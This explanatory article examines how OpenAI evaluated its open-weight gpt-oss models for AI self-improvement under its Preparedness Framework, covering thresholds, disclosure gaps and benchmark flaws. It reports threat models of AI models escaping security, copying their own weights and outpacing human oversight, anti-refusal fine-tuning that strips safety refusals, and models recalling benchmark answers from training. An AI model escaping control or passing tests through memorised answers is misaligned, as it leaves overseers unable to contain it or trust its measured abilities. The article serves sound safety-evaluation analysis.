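# How OpenAI judged gpt-oss for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework

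## The gpt-oss models and the High threshold for AI self-improvement

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Both have open weights: OpenAI published the numerical parameters that the models acquired in training, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further. Before the release OpenAI tested the larger model for several dangerous capabilities. One of these was AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the level it calls High. How much hung on that finding depends on what High means, and on what OpenAI would have had to do if the answer had gone the other way.

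### The two models

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router in each layer sends every token (a word or part of one) to four small sub-networks, out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. As a result, only 5.1 billion parameters in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller are used for each token. OpenAI also compressed most of the parameters to just over four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 GB.

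Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to repeat that training. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models and use them commercially, and OpenAI added its own usage policy.

Both models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. It used techniques similar to those behind o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 whose weights OpenAI has not released. In the same phase of training, the gpt-oss models learned to search the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer supplies.

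A user can set the gpt-oss models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a line in the instructions, and higher effort produces longer chains of thought. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing this setting, because the effort level can change the score substantially. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools got 50.4% right at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

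### What changes when the weights are public

OpenAI runs most of its models on its own servers, so if a problem turns up after launch, it can add a filter, watch for suspicious requests, ban an account or switch the model off. It gave up these controls over gpt-oss by releasing the weights. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could then retrain the models to bypass safety refusals or to be better at causing harm, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. It called its document a "model card" instead of the usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety.

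By comparison, OpenAI released a hosted product the same summer, ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks with a browser and a terminal. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that in July 2025 the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, activated the matching safeguards, and launched it. Launching a High model this way depends on the developer controlling users' access to it.

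### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

"High" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI (2025) first applied it a day later, to o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

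OpenAI pays closest attention to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each category has two thresholds: High, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, for those that open an unprecedented route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had no Critical model when it wrote version 2 of the framework. Astra became the first in September 2026, for cybersecurity, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*.

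OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as work by outside experts. The group is not bound by the scores, and OpenAI describes its judgment as holistic, taking into account other factors such as how sound the test methods were.

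The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can bring an existing model back under review, because an assessment of a hosted model may no longer hold once anyone can alter it.

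Version 2 of the framework governed the gpt-oss release, but OpenAI is now revising it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. OpenAI was still using the self-improvement category in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included a section on the evaluations for the High threshold.

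### What High and Critical mean for self-improvement

A model is High in this category if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as researchers get used to better tools. The definition concerns help to OpenAI's own staff, so it suits a model kept inside the company somewhat better than one released to the public.

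The Critical threshold means that AI research runs without people. OpenAI gives two alternative signs of it. The early sign is an agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The late sign is generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, happening five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is one such improvement in four weeks, which implies that it took about twenty weeks in 2024.

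The harm OpenAI associates with Critical is a loss of oversight. New capabilities and risks could outpace the company's practices for finding and containing them, so much that people might lose control of the system. OpenAI describes no catastrophe for High, which serves as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made real progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly judges that the bar for High is not too high and that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

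OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category only after its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had covered it under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself in the wild or steal its own weights. A model then reached High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) that trains a new model to be better at editing code. A model reached Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably, escape under current security, or do AI research with full autonomy.

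Version 2 made self-improvement a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet tie to thresholds. OpenAI argued that self-improvement needs different tests and carries a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in capabilities that is hard to track. The split also changed the definition of High from a kind of task the model could do, as it was in 2023, to the model's effect on the output of a whole research staff. The new definition, in use since 2025, is harder to measure against.

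### Could OpenAI publish the weights of a High model?

For High biological capability, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires both, plus safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. For High self-improvement capability, the framework's table lists only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, interprets the framework the same way and tentatively favors requiring misalignment safeguards too when such a model is used internally.

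The controls listed in an appendix include modelling of internal and external threats, several layers of physical and network defence, encryption, multi-factor authentication, access logs, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. Most of these are general principles, and according to the same commentary, nobody can judge a level of security from them. The appendix does not mention model weights by name. The closest rule is that access to models, "especially those presenting High capabilities", must be strictly limited.

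That rule more likely limits who inside OpenAI may access a model's internals than bans publishing a High model, since it appears among provisions on job functions and employee logins. The wording does not support a publication ban either. The rule applies to all models, though more strongly to High ones, so if it forbade publication, it would have forbidden publishing gpt-oss as well.

OpenAI does not state in the framework whether it could release the weights of a model that is High for self-improvement, so the case against release is an inference from the purpose of security controls. In the 2023 version, OpenAI said that at High risk it would harden its security so that nobody could get around its protections by exfiltration, meaning copying a model out of the company. Possible measures included tighter access to model weights and running the model only in restricted environments. Publishing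 the weights gives outsiders the access that these controls are meant to prevent, so if security is the only safeguard for such a model, releasing the weights would remove that safeguard.

There are two decent replies. One is that protection may end when OpenAI chooses to release a model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet new AI laws. Its security measures cover "unreleased model weights", which may exempt released ones. But that exemption would apply at every level of capability, so the High requirement would place no limit on an open release, which can hardly be its purpose.

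The other reply is better. OpenAI says it acts at High to be ready for Critical, and publishing one High model would leave the company's defences around its successor intact. But OpenAI tracks the category because it fears an acceleration that is hard to track. A public model that gave every research group the equivalent of a capable engineer per researcher would speed up work where OpenAI could not observe it.

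The framework also says OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open release would have trouble meeting the last condition. If the other developer had published its model's weights, OpenAI could not publish its own and still claim tighter security.

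OpenAI probably could not have published the weights of a model it rated High for self-improvement without bending or rewriting its policy. The policy's logic rules out such a release, although leadership has the power to accept a remaining risk and could have approved one anyway. A hosted model with the same rating would have launched under stricter security, but for gpt-oss the rating would probably have determined whether it launched at all.

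### Terms for reading the test results

The tests that informed this decision were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models on equal terms. They measure what the High threshold describes only indirectly. The threshold describes a change in the productivity of a research staff, while a benchmark measures success on sample tasks that seem related to it.

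A language model only produces text. To let it work on a codebase, testers use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results and manages its attempts. The same model can score quite differently in different scaffolds. For some of its coding tests, OpenAI used an internal scaffold designed for editing files and debugging in repeated small steps.

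Hidden tests, a common way to grade code, are automatic checks that run on the finished work and that the model cannot see beforehand. If the task is to repair a function that miscounts days in leap years, the hidden tests call the repaired function with a range of dates and compare its answers with the right ones. Hiding the tests prevents the model from writing code that merely satisfies them. OpenAI compares the model's position to that of a real software engineer.

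The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Luck affects any one attempt, so testers often run each task several times and average the results. A task solved in three of four runs then counts as 0.75. For its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI instead used pass@12, which counts a task as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt scores 10% on pass@1 and about 72% on pass@12.

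Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, through better prompts, more reasoning, stronger scaffolds or extra training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI commits in the framework to testing at the highest settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* fairly objects that such a test is meant to find an upper bound, which would require an added margin for future improvements in elicitation, and that OpenAI mentions no such margin. OpenAI does say that testers should match their methods to the access outsiders will have, and gives the example of fine-tuning the model (training it further) if its weights will be public.

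## What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its conclusion on self-improvement in one sentence that also covers the other two Tracked Categories. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, in its default form, "does not reach our indicative thresholds for High capability" in any of the three on automated tests. A later part of the card repeats the sentence almost word for word and adds no detail on self-improvement.

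This sentence claims less than "gpt-oss-120b is not High", because it concerns test scores, whereas High concerns a model's effect on a whole research staff. It also covers only the default model that people download, before any further training. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed tests of versions that staff had deliberately retrained for harm, and had concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability". The card contains no such conclusion for self-improvement.

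OpenAI's researchers were blunter in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which examined the worst that attackers could do with the model. They wrote that self-improvement "is not close to high capability" and that gpt-oss clearly lacks what a High rating requires. They also said they were not trying to determine the release's risk level, so their assessment is good evidence of what people inside the company believed but does not replace the advisory group's decision.

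OpenAI opens the card's section on self-improvement by stating that the gpt-oss models "do not demonstrate improved performance" on the relevant software engineering and AI research tasks, and that o3 and o4-mini are still the best models on all the benchmarks. These statements compare gpt-oss with other models but don't mention the High threshold. To conclude from them that gpt-oss is below High, a reader has to assume that o3 and o4-mini are too. Wallace and colleagues supply that premise, placing existing frontier models "solidly below" the threshold for self-improvement. The argument then works fairly well, provided that the benchmarks rank models roughly by the capability the threshold is about.

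### Three evaluations in the card, five in the paper

OpenAI published results from three evaluations: SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs and PaperBench. The gpt-oss card does not include MLE-bench, which people often list with these three. OpenAI reported MLE-bench results the same week in the system card for GPT-5, a closed model, which may explain the confusion.

In Appendix B of their paper, Wallace and colleagues list five evaluations for self-improvement and direct readers to the card for them.

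| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Named by Wallace and colleagues | Results in the gpt-oss card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes by OpenAI staff | Yes | Yes |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Lancer | Do paid freelance programming jobs | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Research Engineer interviews | Answer questions from OpenAI's hiring interviews | Yes | No |
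| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | No | No |

According to the appendix, OpenAI ran the five evaluations on both the released model and an "anti-refusal" version. It made the second version with an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. OpenAI does not mention an anti-refusal version in the text of the card's self-improvement section. This omission probably matters little, because a model has few reasons to refuse an ordinary coding task. Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss never refused even on the cybersecurity tests. The missing SWE-Lancer and interview results matter more, because they would have added two kinds of work to the evidence.

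Other versions of the card don't include the results either. What appears to be the earliest version has the same three evaluations under the same two opening sentences. OpenAI then made small corrections elsewhere, such as changing the name of a simulated hacking target from "Spareshub" to "Online Retailer" and adding a note that it had used jailbreak prompts (wording designed to get around refusals) on rival open models. The current web version adds the number of SWE-bench tasks, 477, to that benchmark's label, but still omits SWE-Lancer and the interviews.

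The model card mentions the missing tests only once. When OpenAI explains how it scored SWE-bench Verified, it contrasts the method with the one for "OpenAI interviews", an evaluation the card doesn't describe. The phrase could be left over from a draft that included the interview results, or OpenAI could have copied the passage from an older model's card. The appendix may also list tests that OpenAI planned but never ran on gpt-oss. A drafting mistake seems more likely than concealment, because a company hiding two results would be unlikely to name the tests in a companion paper.

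The mismatch still matters because OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to publishing the scope of its testing for major deployments, along with capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasoning for the decision to deploy. It may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property, but it gives no such reason in the card. If OpenAI did run all five evaluations, it did not disclose the full scope of its testing.

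### What a reader cannot check

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss scored below its thresholds for self-improvement, but it did not publish those thresholds. It did publish one for TroubleshootingBench, a biology test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs answer the questions, used their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold, and reported that every model scored below it. Readers can check this result by comparing the model's score in the chart with the threshold.

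The biology section is not fully transparent either. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI does not explain which figure counts towards High. But the biology section at least includes human scores, while the self-improvement section has none, even though its High threshold refers to a mid-career research engineer.

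METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI about its criteria for High while reviewing part of the gpt-oss testing. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again after the companion paper came out, OpenAI said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested a compromise in which developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

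That exchange concerned biology, and it is unknown whether OpenAI registered thresholds for self-improvement in the same way. The framework calls for indicative thresholds on all its automated evaluations, and the verdict makes sense only if they exist. Without the numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether gpt-oss-120b fell far short of the thresholds or just short.

The scores are also hard to find because OpenAI shows them in charts without repeating the values in the text. On SWE-bench Verified, it comments that all models performed similarly and that o4-mini scored one percentage point above o3, so readers learn little about gpt-oss. A general capability table elsewhere in the card gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 62.4% on this benchmark at high reasoning effort. On the pull-request test, OpenAI writes that the gpt-oss models were only two points behind o4-mini, without giving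 either score. It does not comment on PaperBench, the test closest to actual research.

OpenAI also leaves unclear how it set up gpt-oss for two of the evaluations. In its step-by-step account of the pull-request evaluation, the system that edits the code is "ChatGPT agent", the hosted product from July 2025. OpenAI apparently carried the wording over from that product's system card, which it had published less than three weeks earlier. It very likely tested gpt-oss, since it reports a gpt-oss result directly below. But the error remains in all three versions of the card, and the passage does not show which tools and scaffold gpt-oss had. For SWE-bench, OpenAI describes an internal scaffold and an average over four tries for o3 and o4-mini, but does not state whether gpt-oss had the same.

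### Who reviewed what

The Safety Advisory Group very likely saw the self-improvement scores, since those scores belong in the Capabilities Report. But in the card, OpenAI describes the group's review only for the versions of gpt-oss-120b it fine-tuned for biology and for cybersecurity.

The outside review had the same limits. It concerned the method of malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI applied only to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI consulted METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They saw an early draft of the companion paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and they had an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. SecureBio also tested gpt-oss-120b itself, on biosecurity tasks.

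METR described the terms of its involvement in October 2025. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations had to improve elicitation or add evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and take OpenAI no more than 14 business days to carry out. The test transcripts METR initially received came from a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request, but reports that its conclusions did not change. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 8 of its 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. METR rated the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High, as partially addressed.

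METR is best known for measuring how well AI agents handle long technical tasks, including AI research. It was probably the best placed of the three reviewers to judge the self-improvement evidence, but OpenAI asked it about biology and hacking.

The framework allows this uneven treatment. OpenAI calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations" and the deeper investigations "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour). If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the advisory group need not ask for a deep dive. For self-improvement, OpenAI published results only from scalable evaluations. It explains in the card that it went further for biology and cybersecurity because those were the two categories in which it saw a plausible chance that fine-tuning could raise the model to High.

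That is a reasonable way to use limited effort if the scalable tests track the capability well and the thresholds are set correctly. OpenAI also writes in the framework that periodic deep dives should validate the scalable tests. The gpt-oss card neither includes nor cites such a validation for self-improvement, so readers have to trust that the tests are good and the thresholds are correct.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised OpenAI for fine-tuning gpt-oss, seeking useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had adopted. The praise is fair, but OpenAI did none of those three things for self-improvement.

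thezvi also objects to an omission of another kind. The card does not mention distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. gpt-oss shows its reasoning unfiltered, and thezvi expected rival laboratories, especially in China, to learn from it how OpenAI trains its models and to narrow the gap. A release can therefore speed up AI research even if the model is a poor research engineer. OpenAI's definition of High concerns help to its own researchers, so leaving distillation out of this category is consistent with the framework. It does mean that the verdict covers only one of the ways in which publishing the weights could accelerate the field.

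### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to label content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on these models contains no self-improvement evaluation and doesn't mention the category. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training. Those estimates had never included a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for AI research, so the only self-improvement finding that could carry over was the one for the default model.

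The omission is defensible. According to a footnote in the framework, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have grown significantly. Training a model to classify content is unlikely to make it better at research engineering.

OpenAI has since released at least one more open-weight model. LLM Reference's directory page *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists a tool for detecting and redacting personal information, which is also a narrow use. OpenAI has continued to give an explicit verdict on self-improvement for its closed flagship models. In July 2026, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three models in that family reached High for self-improvement, although OpenAI was treating all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

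## Coding tasks graded by hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI PRs, two of the three evaluations that OpenAI reported for self-improvement, work in nearly the same way. Testers take a change that a programmer once made to some software, restore the code to just before that change, and ask the model to make it. They then run hidden tests to check whether the model succeeded. Most of the differences in what the two evaluations can show arise because SWE-bench Verified uses public software, while OpenAI PRs uses OpenAI's own code.

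### How a SWE-bench task works

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". To address an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which usually contains the new code and some unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the software. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, builds its tasks from issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that OpenAI had people check for fairness.

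One good task in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had found that a function named kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1), because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. The task runs like this:

1. Testers restore SymPy's code to the version from before the fix.
2. The model receives the text of the issue and access to the code. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests.
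3. The model edits the files, and its edits together form a "patch".
4. Testers run the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here they check that kernS now handles the expression correctly.
5. Testers also run tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to find out whether the patch has broken anything unrelated.

The model solves the task only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes a crash but breaks an existing feature scores the same as an empty patch.

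### Choosing the tasks

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, the repaired code had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. A model is shown the issue but not that discussion, so it could fix the problem sensibly and still have almost no chance of passing.

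OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% of all tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and many tasks had both problems. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks, taking as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the rest at random.

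Most of the 500 tasks are still short. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them, 15 minutes to an hour for 259, and more than an hour for 45. These estimates assume that the developer can solve the task. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks, but gave no figure.

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy under the old version of its Preparedness Framework, and warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of even that level. OpenAI did not build the benchmark to detect High capability, but version 2 of the framework has no Medium level, and by August 2025 OpenAI was using the same benchmark as evidence about High. A low enough score could help rule out that a model matches a strong research engineer, since such an engineer can fix small, well-described bugs,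 but no score, however high, could show that it does.

For its own runs, OpenAI uses a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks, which it has validated on its internal infrastructure. The score is pass@1, and for o3 and o4-mini OpenAI averaged it over four attempts per task. For example, if a model solved one task in all four attempts, another in three and a third in none, the tasks would count as 1, 0.75 and 0, and the score across the three would be 1.75 divided by 3, or 58.3%. Four attempts at each of the 477 tasks make 1,908 attempts, so one percentage point corresponds to about 19 successful attempts, or a little under five whole tasks.

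### The gpt-oss scores on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gives these scores in the card's general table of capabilities:

| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.9% | 37.4% |
| Medium | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| High | 62.4% | 60.7% |

The chart in the card's self-improvement section may show a different run, since OpenAI does not make clear how it set up gpt-oss for that chart. For the general table, OpenAI used the models' default instructions and tested coding both with and without a tool for running terminal commands, but it does not say which set-up produced the SWE-bench figures. So 62.4% is the best published figure for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI may have based its verdict on a different one.

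If the score does refer to the 477 tasks, it amounts to about 298 of them solved. Including the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out wouldn't have changed the score much. On the full 500, gpt-oss-120b would have scored between 59.5%, if it failed all 23, and 64.1%, if it solved them all.

Effort affected the scores more than model size did. The smaller model gained 23 points between low and high effort. At medium effort it scored slightly higher than the larger model, which has more than five times as many parameters, and at high effort it was less than two points behind. On Aider Polyglot, another coding benchmark in the same table, gpt-oss-120b led by ten points at high effort (44.4% against 34.2%). SWE-bench Verified may therefore be rather poor at distinguishing these models. That weakens OpenAI's argument a little, because the argument depends on ranking gpt-oss against o3 and o4-mini.

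It is also hard to tell whether 62.4% is a low score. An engineer who failed more than a third of short bug fixes at work would be a poor hire, but engineers at work can ask the person who reported the bug what they meant and run the project's new tests before submitting a fix. On this benchmark, an engineer would get one try, in an unfamiliar codebase, against tests that sometimes require an unstated detail. Without a human score under the same conditions, 62.4% does not establish that gpt-oss-120b was worse at fixing bugs than a mid-career engineer.

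### OpenAI's own pull requests

OpenAI PRs is closer to the wording of the High threshold, which is about help for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says the test is meant to measure "if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer".

Each task starts from a pull request by an OpenAI employee. Testers restore the internal repository to its state before the pull request and give the model a prompt describing the required change. The model then works as an agent, running commands and Python code and editing files until it finishes. Hidden tests check the result, and the attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. People wrote the prompts, the tests and some "hints", but OpenAI does not explain when a model sees the hints.

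OpenAI gives no example of a task in the card, so here is an invented one. An employee changes a training program to save its progress hourly instead of daily. The prompt describes the new schedule. The hidden tests simulate a few hours of training, count the saved files and check that the program can restart from the latest one.

Someone writing a prompt for an evaluation can check it against the hidden tests to make sure it mentions everything they require, whereas users write GitHub issues for other people to read and discuss. But OpenAI mentions only "task-specific" tests for OpenAI PRs, while SWE-bench also checks that the rest of the software still works. If OpenAI PRs has no such check, a model could pass while damaging something else.

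The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini. OpenAI doesn't distinguish the two sizes when it reports this, so they presumably scored about the same. Without an absolute score, readers can learn little from the comparison. The same gap could separate scores of 8% and 10%, from models that can do almost none of an OpenAI engineer's coding, or scores of 58% and 60%, from models that can do more than half of a sample of it.

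Because the tasks are private, their answers are not on the public web. A model's training data is therefore much less likely to have included them, provided that OpenAI also keeps them out of the internal data it might train on. An agent with internet access can't look them up either. When METR, the nonprofit evaluator, ran an agent on open-source tasks in 2025, it had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the human's pull request on GitHub. The private tasks are also actual work from an AI laboratory, so they are closer to AI research than the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are bug fixes for general-purpose Python libraries.

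Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the test. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the card how many tasks there are, and a gap of two percentage points would be one task out of 50 but ten out of 500. Readers also can't tell whether a typical task takes an employee twenty minutes or a week, or how OpenAI chose the pull requests. That choice probably matters a lot, because hidden tests suit some work much better than others. A test can check in seconds whether a program saves a file on schedule, but it can't easily check whether a change to the training method improves a model if finding out takes days of computing.

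Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and repeat the SWE-bench Verified run, but not the more relevant pull-request run, which only OpenAI can repeat.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about half a year after releasing gpt-oss. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins by noting that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

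OpenAI picked 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team checked any flaws they reported. The engineers found flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%) serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible for anyone to solve.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One such task was to add type information to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests load a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three separate problems with one function, and the tests checked all three, but the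 task described only the last. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two.

All 82 tasks had passed review in 2024, when a severe rating from any of three developers would have removed a task, so hidden tests are evidently hard to check by reading them.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share is probably higher because OpenAI audited only tasks that had given o3 trouble. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is confident that the share is between 5% and 10%, partly because the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes the maintainers merged. But a good fix can come with a test that rejects other valid fixes, as in the pylint case. OpenAI's figure looks more reliable because engineers reviewed the tasks individually and could see how the models had failed.

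Faults of this kind make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous when a company is trying to show that the model lacks some ability. If gpt-oss-120b failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved about three-quarters of the others. It would then be noticeably better at software engineering than its 62.4% score indicates, though still only on small tasks.

OpenAI PRs could have the same weakness. The people who wrote its hidden tests also had one finished solution to refer to, and OpenAI doesn't describe any outside review of those tests.

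### Remembered answers

Models can also score well on public tasks because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that training data from the internet probably included some of SWE-bench, since all of it comes from public repositories.

By 2026, OpenAI had direct evidence that a model was using knowledge of a project's later history to solve these tasks. GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

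OpenAI then tested for this systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. One judge model graded how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact original fix from a fragment of a task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the task and the fix from little more than the task's ID number.

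OpenAI did not put gpt-oss through this procedure. The models were still probably exposed to SWE-bench, because their training data had a focus on coding and ran up to June 2024, well after the benchmark came out. If gpt-oss-120b memorised some of the fixes, its score overstates its ability, which strengthens the conclusion that it was below High. Contamination is a bigger problem for the comparison with o3 and o4-mini, because the three models may have memorised different amounts.

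So SWE-bench Verified has two large errors that bias scores in opposite directions and interact with each other, and nobody has measured their net effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a task they had seen in training, because they knew the unstated details needed to pass an unfair test. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore reflect better memory rather than better engineering. At around 60%, where gpt-oss scored, most of the available tasks were still sound, so the benchmark was probably more informative about gpt-oss in 2025 than about the leading models of 2026.

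OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks similar to the earlier one. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

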